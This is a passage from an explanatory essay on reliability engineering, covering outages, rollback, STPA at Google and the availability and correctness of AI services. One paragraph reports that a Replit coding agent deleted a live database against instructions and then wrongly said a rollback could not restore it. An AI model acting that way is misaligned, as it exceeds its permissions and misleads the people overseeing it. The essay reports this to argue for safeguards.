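Engineers tried to fix this by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which restored the old software. Customers were still sending orders with the marker, so Power Peg started on those servers too. The rollback had created a combination of old software and new orders that Knight had never run. Knight had also released the software in stages, beginning on 27 July, but this did not work as a canary release because the marked orders did not arrive until August.

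By the time trading stopped, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. Correct software could not cancel these trades. Knight had to trade out of the positions at a loss, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

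An enforced limit on the size of the error would have helped much more than a faster rollback. The account where the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in about one second. Knight also had no program to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no clear rule for when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

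### Machines that can't receive the fix

The security company CrowdStrike reversed its faulty update of 19 July 2024 after 78 minutes, but many customers needed days to recover. Its Falcon software runs inside the core of Windows and loads early when a computer starts, to catch malicious programs that also start early. CrowdStrike regularly sends it small files describing new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one such file made the software try to read a 21st input when it had only 20. The software read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. Tests had missed the error because the test files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it.

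CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that connected later were safe, but those that had already crashed often crashed again on startup before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. At ten minutes each, repairing them all by hand would take about 1.4 million hours, although some computers needed less work.

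CRN's *CrowdStrike Says 99 Percent Of Windows Sensors Now Online* reports that more than 97% of Falcon installations on Windows were online by 25 July and about 99% by 29 July. These figures overstate the speed of the repair because they include computers that never crashed. Delta Air Lines' chief executive put the airline's costs at $500 million, including hotels for stranded passengers and revenue lost to cancelled flights.

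CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, but not the small files. It has since added staged releases for those too. If engineers had sent the file to 1% of computers first and stopped there, it would still have crashed about 85,000 machines, leaving a lot of manual work. A computer that returned to the previous file by itself after a crash would need no technician, because the repair would not depend on a connection that the fault had broken.

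### Secrets and published files

A company can make a leaked password useless by replacing it, but it can't give a patient a new medical history. After a leak, engineers can fix the security flaw, but they have to rely on people to delete their copies when asked. Shutting down an AI agent that has broken into another company's systems during a test doesn't erase anything it has already passed on.

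A company can't recall a file once it is public, even if the company never meant to publish it. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its LLaMA language model. Within about a week, somebody had posted them publicly. Meta could no longer recall the model or force anyone to install a safer version.

An AI company that keeps its weights on its own servers has much more control. OpenAI was able to withdraw a faulty update to GPT-4o in 2025 because users reached the model through its service, but it could not withdraw answers they had already read.

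### Deleted data

Deleted data can often be restored if a copy survives and somebody knows how to put it back. On 5 April 2022 Atlassian, which makes software for tracking work, cut off 775 customers by mistake. It restored the first on 8 April and the last by 18 April. No customer lost more than five minutes of data, but some could not access their data for up to 14 days.

An Atlassian maintenance script had run in the wrong mode and with the wrong list of sites, according to iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*. Atlassian had backups from which it could restore a single customer who had accidentally deleted something, or all customers into a new environment after a disaster. But it had not automated restoring several hundred customers into a system that everyone else was still using. The deletion also removed contact details, which delayed messages to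 those affected, one customer told TechTarget.

This outage would use only a small part of a typical error budget. More than 99.6% of customers had no disruption, so even if every affected customer had waited the full 14 days, downtime would average at most about 80 minutes across all customers. A 99.9% yearly availability target allows 8.76 hours. But that average does not show that some companies could not use their own records for two weeks.

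Atlassian (2022) later promised to use "soft deletes", which hide data for a time before erasing it, throughout its systems. It also planned to roll out deletions in stages and test how to reverse them. Soft deletion gives people time to notice a mistake, but it is a poor fit for data that a company must erase quickly for legal or privacy reasons.

### Agents that can delete things

AI agents can make the same mistakes as Atlassian's script, and they can also choose the command themselves. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no more changes. The agent told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Operators should therefore use the database or a rehearsal to find out whether an agent's action can be reversed, and never rely on the agent's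 account.

Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. This is more dependable than an instruction because the agent can't damage a database it has no permission to change. Backups need the same protection. If the agent's password also gives access to the backups, one wrong command can destroy both the database and its backups.

The older methods can be adapted to agents fairly directly. Engineers can place a program between the agent and its tools, much as Brown and Patterson placed one in front of the mail server, and have it save a copy of the data before each change. The program should record the agent's actions as well as the instructions that led to them. Rollback recovery can replay a program only if the log captures everything that could have turned out differently, and a language model given the same instructions may act differently the second time.

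Sagas are harder to adapt because the agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can write the whole sequence in advance. Engineers can still write a compensating action for each tool. If a tool has none, such as one that sends email, the program can hold each call to that tool until a person approves it.

Suppose an agent has to remove about 200 duplicates from a list of 50,000 customers, but a mistake in its search selects 49,000 records. A limit of 500 deletions per task would stop it after the first 500, and soft deletion would let staff restore those. But if the agent had also emailed those customers to say that their accounts were closed, neither safeguard could unsend the emails.

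Undo also depends on knowing what the agent did. If an undo program can't determine whether an action went through, as happened in some of Xu's tests, it might refund a payment that the agent never made. The safeguards that Xu tested reduce this risk but slow the agent down a great deal. That slowdown is reasonable for bank transfers but probably too great for editing a draft.

### Telling in advance whether an action is reversible

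Before allowing an action, engineers can list what it might change if it goes wrong. They can treat it as reversible if they control everything on the list, if their way of restoring it doesn't depend on anything the action might break, and if they can finish in time:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{restore}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $t_{\text{notice}}$ is the time until somebody notices the mistake, $t_{\text{restore}}$ is the time needed to restore the previous state, and $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time until the mistake does harm that restoring that state would not repair. The table applies the rule to some ordinary actions.

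| Action | Who controls what it changes | When lasting harm begins | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the layout of a shop's website | The shop | Perhaps after days, if customers can still order | Yes |
| Soft-deleting customer records for 30 days | The shop | When someone urgently needs a record, or after 30 days | Yes, if staff can restore them before then |
| Paying a supplier, with the payment held until evening | The shop until evening, then the supplier | In the evening | Only until evening |
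| Updating software that customers' laptops need to start | The customers, once a laptop fails to start | Almost at once | Only if the laptop can return to the old version by itself |
| Publishing a model's weights | Anyone who has downloaded them | At the first download | No |

If an action fails the test, engineers can often make it pass by adding a delay or keeping a copy. Otherwise, they have to limit how much the action can do before a person checks the result.

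The estimate of $t_{\text{restore}}$ should come from a rehearsal at the largest scale the mistake could reach. Atlassian knew how to restore one customer but had learned little from that about restoring several hundred at once.

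## Which failures do reliability engineers try to prevent outright?

Reliability engineers have always tried to prevent some failures outright rather than tolerate and repair them. In the earlier example of the contacts app, Google would rather take the service down than let it show private contacts to strangers, because that could destroy users' trust.

### Practices from more dangerous industries

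*Lessons Learned from Other Industries*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book, collects a dozen Google employees' accounts of earlier jobs in fields such as nuclear power, aviation, medicine and finance. On a US Navy nuclear submarine, operating a valve took three people: an operator, a supervisor, and a crew member on the phone to the officer watching the effect. The Navy distrusted automation partly because a computer can make a large, irreparable mistake very quickly. The British nuclear industry, by contrast, automated any response a plant needed within 30 minutes.

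Makers of laser eye surgery machines used automation to remove a class of errors. Doctors used to type in each patient's measurements and could mix up two patients. The machine now photographs the iris during the eye test and checks that it matches before surgery. At one trading company, a team separate from the traders shut the system down if it behaved abnormally, and only that team could restart it. Knight Capital had no clear rule like this when Power Peg began sending trades.

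These accounts are recollections of former jobs and include no failure rates, so they don't show how well the practices worked. Google concluded that it could use error budgets because most of its software doesn't put lives directly at risk.

### Losses with no budget

Eight years later, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) wrote in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* that error budgets had worked well for simple web services, but that some losses in Google's products must now never occur and so have "error budgets of zero". They list privacy breaches, data loss and failures to comply with regulations. Treynor Sloss had earlier called 100% the wrong reliability target for basically everything. The two positions are compatible because a service can be down for 43 minutes a month without ever leaking anyone's data.

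An error budget of zero can't guide engineers' work as an ordinary one does, because a team that must never leak data counts zero leaks until the first one, whether its system is safe or the team has just been lucky. Postmortems also help less, because such rare failures leave few incidents to learn from. Google's engineers therefore needed a way to find dangerous designs before an accident, and they took one from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT.

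### Accidents as a control problem

In Leveson's model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), accidents result from inadequate control over a system rather than from a chain of failures. A controller is any person or program that acts on something else. It needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the thing it controls, and feedback about that thing's condition.

*STPA Primer* uses the term component interaction accident for accidents that can happen without any part failing. For example, a thermostat switches a boiler on and off to keep a room at a target temperature. If someone puts a hot lamp beside its thermometer, the thermostat turns the boiler off and the room goes cold. Every part works, but the feedback is wrong. Perrow's system accident, by contrast, requires several failures.

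Leveson presented her ideas to reliability engineers at a conference in 2019. Nolan (2020), in *Constraints and Controls*, retells one of her examples, in which a fighter pilot on a training exercise selected a dummy missile but fired a live one at another aircraft. An antenna was blocking the dummy's tube, so the plane's selection system switched to another tube, as its designers intended. Nolan also notes that reliability engineers already used part of Leveson's model, since an objective states how a service should behave and an indicator provides the feedback.

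### STPA, using Google's quota system

Engineers use two methods based on STAMP. They investigate past accidents with CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) and search designs for possible ones with STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). STPA needs only paper, pencils and people who know the system. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) divides the method into four steps, which Google's quota system can illustrate.

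Google gives each internal service a quota of computing resources. A program called the rightsizer lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than it was given.

1. The team lists the losses it can't accept, such as an outage of a service that many others need. It then lists the hazards. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. Here the hazard is that a critical service has less quota than it needs, or soon will have.
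2. The team draws the control loops. The rightsizer can tell the quota system to lower a quota, and it receives data about how much each service uses.
3. For each action in the drawing, the team works out when it would be unsafe. There are only four ways, and the table applies them to the rightsizer.
4. For each unsafe action, the team looks for scenarios that could produce it. The controller may decide badly, its feedback may be wrong or missing, its command may never arrive, or the system it controls may not respond properly.

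| Kind of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary action doesn't happen | The rightsizer leaves a huge unused quota in place while another service runs short |
| The action is wrong or inadequate | It cuts a quota below what the service needs |
| The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It cuts a shop's quota the day before a sale |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | It keeps cutting after the service has started to grow again |

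The excessive quota cut is Google's own example, and the others are invented. It happened in 2021 when, according to Falzone and Treynor Sloss, the rightsizer received wrong data about a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using.

They give no figures, but suppose the service used 8,000 machines and the rightsizer always set the quota a quarter above current use, at 10,000. If the data wrongly showed only 1,000 machines in use, the new quota would be 1,250, less than a sixth of what the service needed, even though the calculation was correct. Google's engineers had put much more work into that calculation than into the data it relied on.

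The quota system held the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could stop it if it was wrong. But nobody received a notice, so nobody objected, and the reduction caused a significant outage when it took effect. This accident would have been unusually easy to prevent. Google had weeks to cancel a command that it could probably have cancelled in minutes, and a message to the service's owners might have been enough to avoid the outage.

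Google had a very similar outage in December 2020. SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* summarizes the company's report. Parts of an old quota system reported zero usage for the service that identifies Google's users. A grace period delayed the resulting quota cut, and when it ended, Gmail, YouTube and other services failed for 47 minutes. Google had checks against unintended quota changes, but they didn't cover reports of zero usage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss give a later year and don't name the service, so it's unclear whether they mean the same outage. If they don't, Google had nearly the same accident twice in about a year, and the second was a component failure accident in Perrow's terms.

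STPA also applies to people. Klein and colleagues examine why an engineer might not roll back a release that is causing errors. Two teams may share responsibility and each expect the other to act, or the alarms may go to the wrong group. The rollback may wait in a queue behind other releases. The old version may also fail to start because somebody has shut down a service that only it needed.

### What Google has found with STPA

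Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that Google has found hundreds of scenarios in some of its most complex systems, and that each analysis took engineer-weeks of work. These are their own figures. They don't say how many of the scenarios were likely to cause an outage, or whether Google has had fewer outages since.

In *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, a 2025 Google podcast, Klein describes a planned program for showing closed roads on Google Maps. The program would compare each list of closures with the previous one and add any new closures to the map. Suppose 25th Street first appears in the second list, but the request to add it to the map fails. If the third list also contains 25th Street, the program would find no change and never repeat the request, and drivers could end up in the middle of a parade.

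Reviewers had already approved this design. Five engineers then spent about 27 hours on STPA, including the time to correct the design document, and found seven flaws. The design gave the program no feedback from the map itself, so the engineers added it. The trouble in the road closure example starts with a failed request, so Klein and colleagues aren't quite right to say that no component fails in it. A test that made this request fail would probably have revealed the flaw too, as Yuan and colleagues' study of ordinary bugs suggests, but only after somebody had written the program. Klein and colleagues don't say how many flaws the same engineers would have found in 27 more hours of ordinary review.

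CAST produced a similar result when Google Maps showed wrong city names in six states after importing US census data. In *The Case of the Misnamed Cities*, Barroso (2025) compares CAST with an ordinary root cause analysis, which attributed the errors to inadequate tools for evaluating the data and a poor choice of states to sample. CAST also showed that managers had assumed the data was equally good in every state, and that unclear responsibilities had led two teams to make conflicting repairs. Barroso concludes that Google learned far more from CAST than from the root cause analysis. A good blameless postmortem should also ask what people believed at the time, so part of the improvement may come from a more careful investigation rather than from CAST itself.

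Google first used STPA in 2020. A speaker's biography in *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) mentions its use on "dozens" of critical internal systems, but the method has been hard to spread. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that only about half of those who registered for the first three-day workshop came, and that most attendees didn't try STPA on their own systems.

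Outside Google, an author at Entropic Thoughts applied STPA to the AWS address system that failed in October 2025 and concluded that the method would have revealed the problems beforehand. This is weak evidence, because the author already knew how the accident happened. A fairer test would give the same unbuilt designs to teams with and without STPA and count the serious flaws each team found and missed.

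Google still has large outages. Willison (2025) quotes the company's report on one from 12 June 2025, six months after the article by Falzone and Treynor Sloss. Engineers had released new quota-checking code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, so the gradual release never tested it. A policy with blank fields then reached every region within seconds and made the program crash repeatedly in each one. It's unclear whether anyone had applied STPA to this system, so the outage doesn't show that the method missed something.

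The published examples about quotas, road closures and city names also concern outages and bad map data, not losses like the privacy breaches that led Google to STPA. And Google rarely finishes an analysis. Klein says his team usually stops after about 20% of an STPA because it has found so much by then, and that it chooses repairs partly by their cost. Snover, a senior Google engineer, calls the MIT researchers "absolutists" because they expect engineers to deal with every scenario, as they would for a nuclear plant. Google's approach is sensible for road closures, but it's hard to reconcile with a budget of zero.

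### Checking a design by computer

Engineers can also prevent some failures through formal verification. They describe a design in a mathematical language such as TLA+, and a program then checks whether the design can reach any state that breaks a stated rule. Klein says that STPA differs because analysts don't try to define a system's behaviour exhaustively.

AWS has used TLA+ on several of its services. Newcombe and colleagues report in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) that it revealed a flaw in DynamoDB that could have lost data. Reviews and tests had missed the flaw, which took at least 35 steps to trigger. But with TLA+, engineers can check only what they have described. Their model covered how DynamoDB copies data between machines, whereas the outage of October 2025 began in separate programs that manage its addresses.

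### Leveson against Perrow

*High reliability organizations* (2019) notes that Leveson studies the same kind of accident as Perrow but is more confident that engineers can prevent it. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2015), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticize Perrow's theory and a rival school for, among other things, confusing reliability with safety. In Klein's example, a butter knife is perfectly reliable but not safe in an electrical socket. Taking down the contacts app, by contrast, makes it less reliable but safer.

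STPA applies the point that Dulac and colleagues made against Perrow, that designers can limit harm without foreseeing every cause. On Perrow's tanker, nobody would have foreseen a path from the oil tank to the engine room, but a designer could still have identified oil vapour in the engine room as a hazard and installed a detector. Similarly, a rule that no quota may fall below actual use works whatever caused the bad command.

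Perrow would probably reply that the detector is one more part that can fail. A quota check would be useless if it relied on the same wrong data as the rightsizer. Google's delay was a safeguard too, but it didn't help because nobody knew a reduction was waiting. He could add that analysts can only draw the controllers they know about, and a company under pressure to save money will stop the analysis early.

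For many web services, Leveson has the stronger case. The quota system was in danger for weeks, and engineers could have stopped the reduction at any time, so it was tightly coupled only at the end. Private data is harder to protect this way because, although a flaw that exposes it may also remain in the code for months, engineers may have no measurement that reveals it. They may first learn of the flaw when a user sees a stranger's contacts.

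## How often do cloud-served AI systems fail, and how?

An hour-long outage of an AI service doesn't leak secrets or delete data, so engineers can set an error budget for outages. AI companies currently need a larger error budget than most internet services do, partly because computing capacity for large models is expensive and hard to add quickly.

### Serving a model and serving a web page

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires running the model again. The model runs on accelerators, which are graphics processors or similar chips. Until the answer is finished, the chip's memory holds intermediate results for the conversation so far.

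The shop's web server received 500 requests a second and took 0.1 seconds over each, so it had 50 in progress at once. If a model service receives requests at the same rate and takes 20 seconds over each, it has

$$500 \times 20 = 10{,}000$$

in progress, all using accelerator memory. When a machine fails, every unfinished answer on it has to start again.

Long answers can also cause timeouts. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes requests at Microsoft that the front-end servers abandoned but the model eventually completed. This kind of wasted work sustains retry storms. Microsoft's engineers began sending long answers piece by piece, which keeps the connection active. For one customer, timeouts fell from 2.72% of requests to 0.47% between February and March 2025. Most requests on this platform are short, and half finish within 0.28 seconds,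 so an average would hide the problem.

Requests also differ greatly in size. Summarizing a book and answering a one-line question each count as one request, so Microsoft limits the number of tokens waiting as well as the number of requests.

When traffic rises, a web company can start thousands of ordinary servers in minutes. Getting more accelerators takes months, according to the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026). Some providers run the same model on chips from several makers, which gives them more capacity, but their engineers have to maintain and test software for each kind of chip.

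### Uptime and what it counts

OpenAI and Anthropic publish uptime for their chatbots and for their APIs, through which other companies' programs use the models. The table combines figures from OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic (2026) with figures that Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected on 4 September 2026. Brackets show the equivalent downtime over 90 days.

| Provider | Period | API | Chatbot |
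|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% (13 minutes) | 99.91% (1.9 hours) |
| OpenAI | 90 days to 4 September 2026 | 99.94% (1.3 hours) | 99.64% (7.8 hours) |
| Anthropic | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.17% (17.9 hours) | 98.82% (25.5 hours) |
| Anthropic | 90 days to 4 September 2026 | 99.5% (10.8 hours) | 99.4% (13 hours) |

A 99.9% availability target allows 2.2 hours of downtime in 90 days. By that standard, OpenAI's API did well, while Claude had several times the allowed downtime. In *As AI models improve, availability lags behind*, the Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data centres, called an earlier availability figure of 99.05% for Claude's API substandard for business use.

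Ordinary cloud services usually aim for 99.9% or 99.99% availability, but they don't always achieve it. The DynamoDB outage of October 2025 lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes, about as much downtime as a 99.99% target allows in three years. So it would be unfair to compare an AI company's actual availability with another company's target.

AI companies' availability percentages can also understate the outages users experience. OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes, according to Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*. They applied this rule to the public records of eight AI services up to August 2024. ChatGPT had 5,185 minutes of outages over about 18 months. The rule reduced this to 2,744 minutes, which raised ChatGPT's calculated availability from 99.36% to 99.66%.

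Most of the incidents Chu and colleagues studied were short. The median incident took between 46 and 79 minutes to resolve, depending on the service, and over 90% ended within ten hours. But incidents were frequent, and half of ChatGPT's began within about two days of the previous one. They were most common during working hours on the American west coast, when engineers make changes and many customers are busy, so either or both could explain the pattern.

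Outside counts suggest that disruptions have become more common. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports an analysis of complaints on the website Downdetector, which counted a day as a serious disruption if complaints about an app exceeded ten times its median. Four AI apps had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the same quarter of 2026, including 39 for Claude. This measure may exaggerate the trend, because an app that gains users will get more complaints from an equally bad outage.

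### A second provider as insurance

Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different companies and suggested using one provider as a backup for another. Their figures make this advice look slightly too optimistic. ChatGPT had an outage on about 11% of all days in its record, but on 24% of the days when Claude had one (7 of 29). The numbers are small, and both services fail more often on weekdays, so the overlap may not reflect a shared cause. Even so, a customer can't reliably estimate how often both will be down by multiplying the two failure rates.

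On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all had problems within hours of each other, while Google reported no outage for Gemini. Some news outlets blamed a Microsoft data centre region, but Notebookcheck found no record of a failure there. OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error, according to International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*, which doesn't explain the problems with Claude and Grok. Customers can't easily find out what infrastructure two providers share, so they can't tell how well a second subscription protects them against outages.

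### What Microsoft's engineers found

Public records rarely show why an incident happened. For *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), Chen, Yan and colleagues used Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. They compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with the same number from its other cloud services, and examined the causes of the most serious AI incidents by hand.

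Infrastructure caused 27.2% of these serious incidents, configuration 24.5%, bugs in code 21.5%, incorrect use by customers 14.1%, and operators' errors the remaining 12.7%. An engineer who had never worked on AI would be familiar with all of these causes, though not with some of the symptoms. For example, faulty graphics processors sometimes made a model produce gibberish.

AI incidents took an average of 1.12 units of time to bring under control, compared with 0.65 for incidents in other services. (Microsoft doesn't disclose the length of a unit.) People, rather than monitoring programs, detected 38.3% of AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents elsewhere, and incidents that people report tend to take longer. But AI incidents were slower to resolve in every category of detection, severity and repair that Chen and colleagues examined, so late detection can't be the whole explanation.

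Part of the gap may be due to the AI services' immaturity. Nearly half of them were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The records end in early 2024, so the gap may have narrowed since.

Ranganathan and colleagues studied a narrower and more recent set of 156 serious incidents on one Microsoft platform from April to June 2025 and sorted the incidents into four categories.

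| Category | Incidents | Common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine, the program that runs the model | 94 (60%) | Timeouts, exhausted memory or processors, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 31 (20%) | Faulty machines, wrong deployment settings |
| Model configuration | 25 (16%) | Missing or incorrect information attached to requests |
| Operations | 6 (4%) | Problems during releases, badly set alerts |

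Timeouts and exhausted resources in the inference engine account for about two-fifths of the 156 incidents. This supports the view that capacity is the main problem, although slow software can also exhaust a machine's resources.

In 75 of the incidents, engineers only watched until the service recovered. They used a hotfix, an urgent change to code or settings, in 44 and added capacity in 15. They ended 14 incidents by restarting machines and seven by sending traffic elsewhere. Ranganathan and colleagues recommend automating restarts and rerouting because both work quickly, whereas engineers have to write and check a hotfix. A quarter of the incidents that began in May took more than about 49 hours to bring under control.

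About 96% of the incidents affected only one endpoint, the address at which a customer's programs reach a model. This suggests that engineers had isolated the endpoints well. But the sample contains no incidents from Microsoft's two highest severity levels, so we can't tell from it how well that isolation works in a very large outage.

### OpenAI, 11 December 2024

OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes an outage that affected all of the company's services for more than four hours. The outage began with a new telemetry service, which collects measurements for monitoring the system. OpenAI runs its software on hundreds of clusters of machines using Kubernetes, whose control plane assigns work to the machines.

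The new service made every machine send demanding requests to its cluster's control plane. The cost of each request grew with the size of the cluster, as Willison (2024), in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, quotes from the report. If a cluster has $n$ machines, and each one's requests cost an amount proportional to $n$, then

$$\text{total load} \propto n \times n = n^2$$

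A cluster of 3,000 machines would produce 900 times the load of a test cluster of 100. The load overwhelmed the control planes of most of OpenAI's large clusters.

The machines could have kept running models without a control plane, but they depended on it for DNS. At first they used stored addresses, which delayed the visible failure, according to Best of AI's summary of the report. As those addresses expired, programs could no longer find one another.

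Engineers needed the control planes to remove the telemetry service, but the service had overloaded the control planes so heavily that they couldn't respond. SNAFUcatchers would call this a strange loop. According to BestHub, ChatGPT began to recover substantially at 5:45 p.m. Pacific time, about two and a half hours after the outage started, and the API was fully back at 7:38 p.m. OpenAI planned to release infrastructure changes in smaller stages and to give its engineers a way to reach the control planes even during an overload.

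None of these events depended on what the machines were computing, so the same change could have taken down a large online shop. Static stability, which AWS recommends for this situation, would have let the models keep serving requests while engineers repaired the control planes.

### Interruptions during training

Hardware fails more often when companies train large models, but these failures do much less harm. In a 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 graphics processors, or about one every three hours. All the processors work on one calculation, so if one fails, the rest can stop too.

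After a failure, the training program restarts from its latest checkpoint on working machines. If it saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each interruption loses 15 minutes of work on average, so 419 interruptions would lose about 8% of the 54 days, plus the time to restart. Nobody outside has seen the unfinished model, so the output commit problem doesn't arise. Checkpoints help less when a processor silently computes wrong results, since the error may already be in the saved copy.

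### Slower, fewer or weaker answers

A provider with too many requests can make users wait, refuse some of them, or do less work on each answer. Suppose it can produce 1,000 answers a second with its best model and receives 1,200 requests a second. If it queues the excess, the wait reaches two minutes after ten minutes. That is acceptable for an overnight job but too long for a conversation.

The provider can instead set rate limits, which cap each customer's use, and refuse 200 requests a second. When heavy use overloaded some of its image and reasoning models, Microsoft similarly limited the work waiting at the load balancer and restricted each client's use. Availability then stabilized.

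As a third option, the provider can send some requests to a smaller model. If this model needs a fifth of the computing power per answer, the provider can answer all 1,200 requests by giving 950 to the large model and 250 to the small one:

$$950 + \frac{250}{5} = 1{,}000$$

Suppose also that the large model is right 95% of the time and the small one 85%. The table compares the results per second.

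| Response to the overload | Right answers | Wrong answers | Refused | Success rate in the server's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse 200 requests | 950 | 50 | 200 | 83% |
| Send 250 to the smaller model | 1,115 | 85 | 0 | 100% |

The smaller model helps 165 more people, which is a strong argument for using it. But it also gives 35 more wrong answers, and the people who get them see no error message to show that anything has changed. Someone whose request is refused can wait or look elsewhere. Keeping the original model but reducing its reasoning time has a similar effect, and an emergency limit on answer length might too.

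The provider can reduce this problem by showing which model wrote each answer and by letting customers choose to get an error instead of a fallback answer. Its engineers should also count fallback answers separately, as the shop's engineers needed to count pages without recommendations. The smaller model has to be running already, with enough machines for the extra work, because starting it during an overload would add to the demand for scarce accelerators.

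### How far the SRE toolkit carries over

Most of site reliability engineering's methods for keeping a service available apply to cloud-served AI with little change. AI companies can set objectives, release changes in stages and keep a fault in one part from reaching the others. They apparently already use circuit breakers. The Next Web (2026) reports that during an outage of OpenAI's API, ChatGPT and Codex in July 2026, users saw errors with an internal label ending in "circuit_open".

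Spare capacity is harder to maintain for AI services than for ordinary web services. AWS's three-zone design needs 50% more machines than the work requires, and a company short of accelerators could use those machines to serve more customers or train its next model. Ranganathan and colleagues found that the number of spare accelerators limited how quickly Microsoft could move work away from faulty machines. Retries also add more load when each one may repeat a minute of computation. These are reasons to expect lower availability from an AI service than from an ordinary web service at the same cost, but better planning and more chips would help with both problems.

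The right target depends on what customers use the service for. During an outage on 13 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that some scheduled tasks were running more than two hours late and others had been skipped. A person who gets an error from a chatbot can try again later, but the owner of a skipped task may not find out until they need the result.

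## Can a service-level objective cover the correctness of AI answers?

When an AI service fails to answer a request, its server usually returns an error code, and a program can count those codes. Such counts let Anthropic time an outage on 16 June 2026 almost to the minute. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports that the error rate reached about 10% across its Sonnet and Opus models between 17:23 and 18:00 UTC, and averaged 10% for Opus 4.8 until 19:20. A wrong answer, like silent data corruption, counts as a success in these records, so engineers need a separate indicator for correctness.

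An objective for correctness is easy to write, but it is hard to tell whether a service meets it. If a service gives 1 million answers a day and its target is 98% correct, its error budget is 20,000 wrong answers a day. But nobody knows which answers are wrong, and checking all million would take far more work than any company could do.

### Ways to measure correctness

Engineers can regularly ask the model the same set of questions with known answers and compare its scores from week to week. The scores mislead them if the model saw the questions in training, or if users ask for different things. A test that asks each question in a new conversation would also miss any drop in accuracy as a conversation goes on. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy fell within the first 20 turns of a dialogue even when the tasks got no harder.

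Code can check some answers directly, for example by running tests on a program the model wrote or looking up a price it quoted. These checks are practical to run on every answer, but they cover only what somebody can specify, so they can't establish whether a summary is fair. Programs can also measure whether text is coherent, but coherence is a poor substitute for correctness. In the same study of long conversations, the model's replies grew more alike and stayed coherent as its accuracy fell, so an alarm for a drop in coherence would not have gone off.

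People can read a random sample of real answers. Engineers generally judge the other methods against this kind of review. But human review is slow, and reviewers can miss a well-written mistake in a field they don't know well. Privacy rules may also stop them from reading the conversations.

Users send signals too, such as complaints and clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These signals take almost no effort to collect and come from real use. But someone who asks a question because she doesn't know the answer often can't tell when the reply is wrong, and people may approve of a reply because it agrees with them.

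### How many answers engineers have to grade

Suppose that engineers grade a random sample of answers before and after a change. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of noticing a real fall in accuracy from $p_1$ to $p_2$. The number of answers they need in each sample is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| Accuracy falls from 98% to | Extra wrong answers a day | Answers to grade before and again after |
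|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80,000 | about 130 |
| 96% | 20,000 | about 1,100 |
| 97% | 10,000 | about 3,800 |
| 97.7% | 3,000 | about 37,000 |

At three minutes an answer, a person needs 190 hours to grade 3,800 answers. A program that counts error codes would count that many requests in under six minutes. Engineers can still notice a disastrous release quickly by grading answers, but they may not notice a one-point fall in correctness for weeks, even though it uses up the error budget at one and a half times the permitted rate.

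Engineers can measure correctness better before a release by asking the old and new versions the same questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which looks only at questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If 1.2% of answers change from right to wrong and 0.2% change from wrong to right, about 1,100 questions are enough to detect the one-point fall in accuracy. The paper reports that the test can detect falls as small as 0.3%. The test is a good check on a release, but it depends on the questions resembling what users ask.

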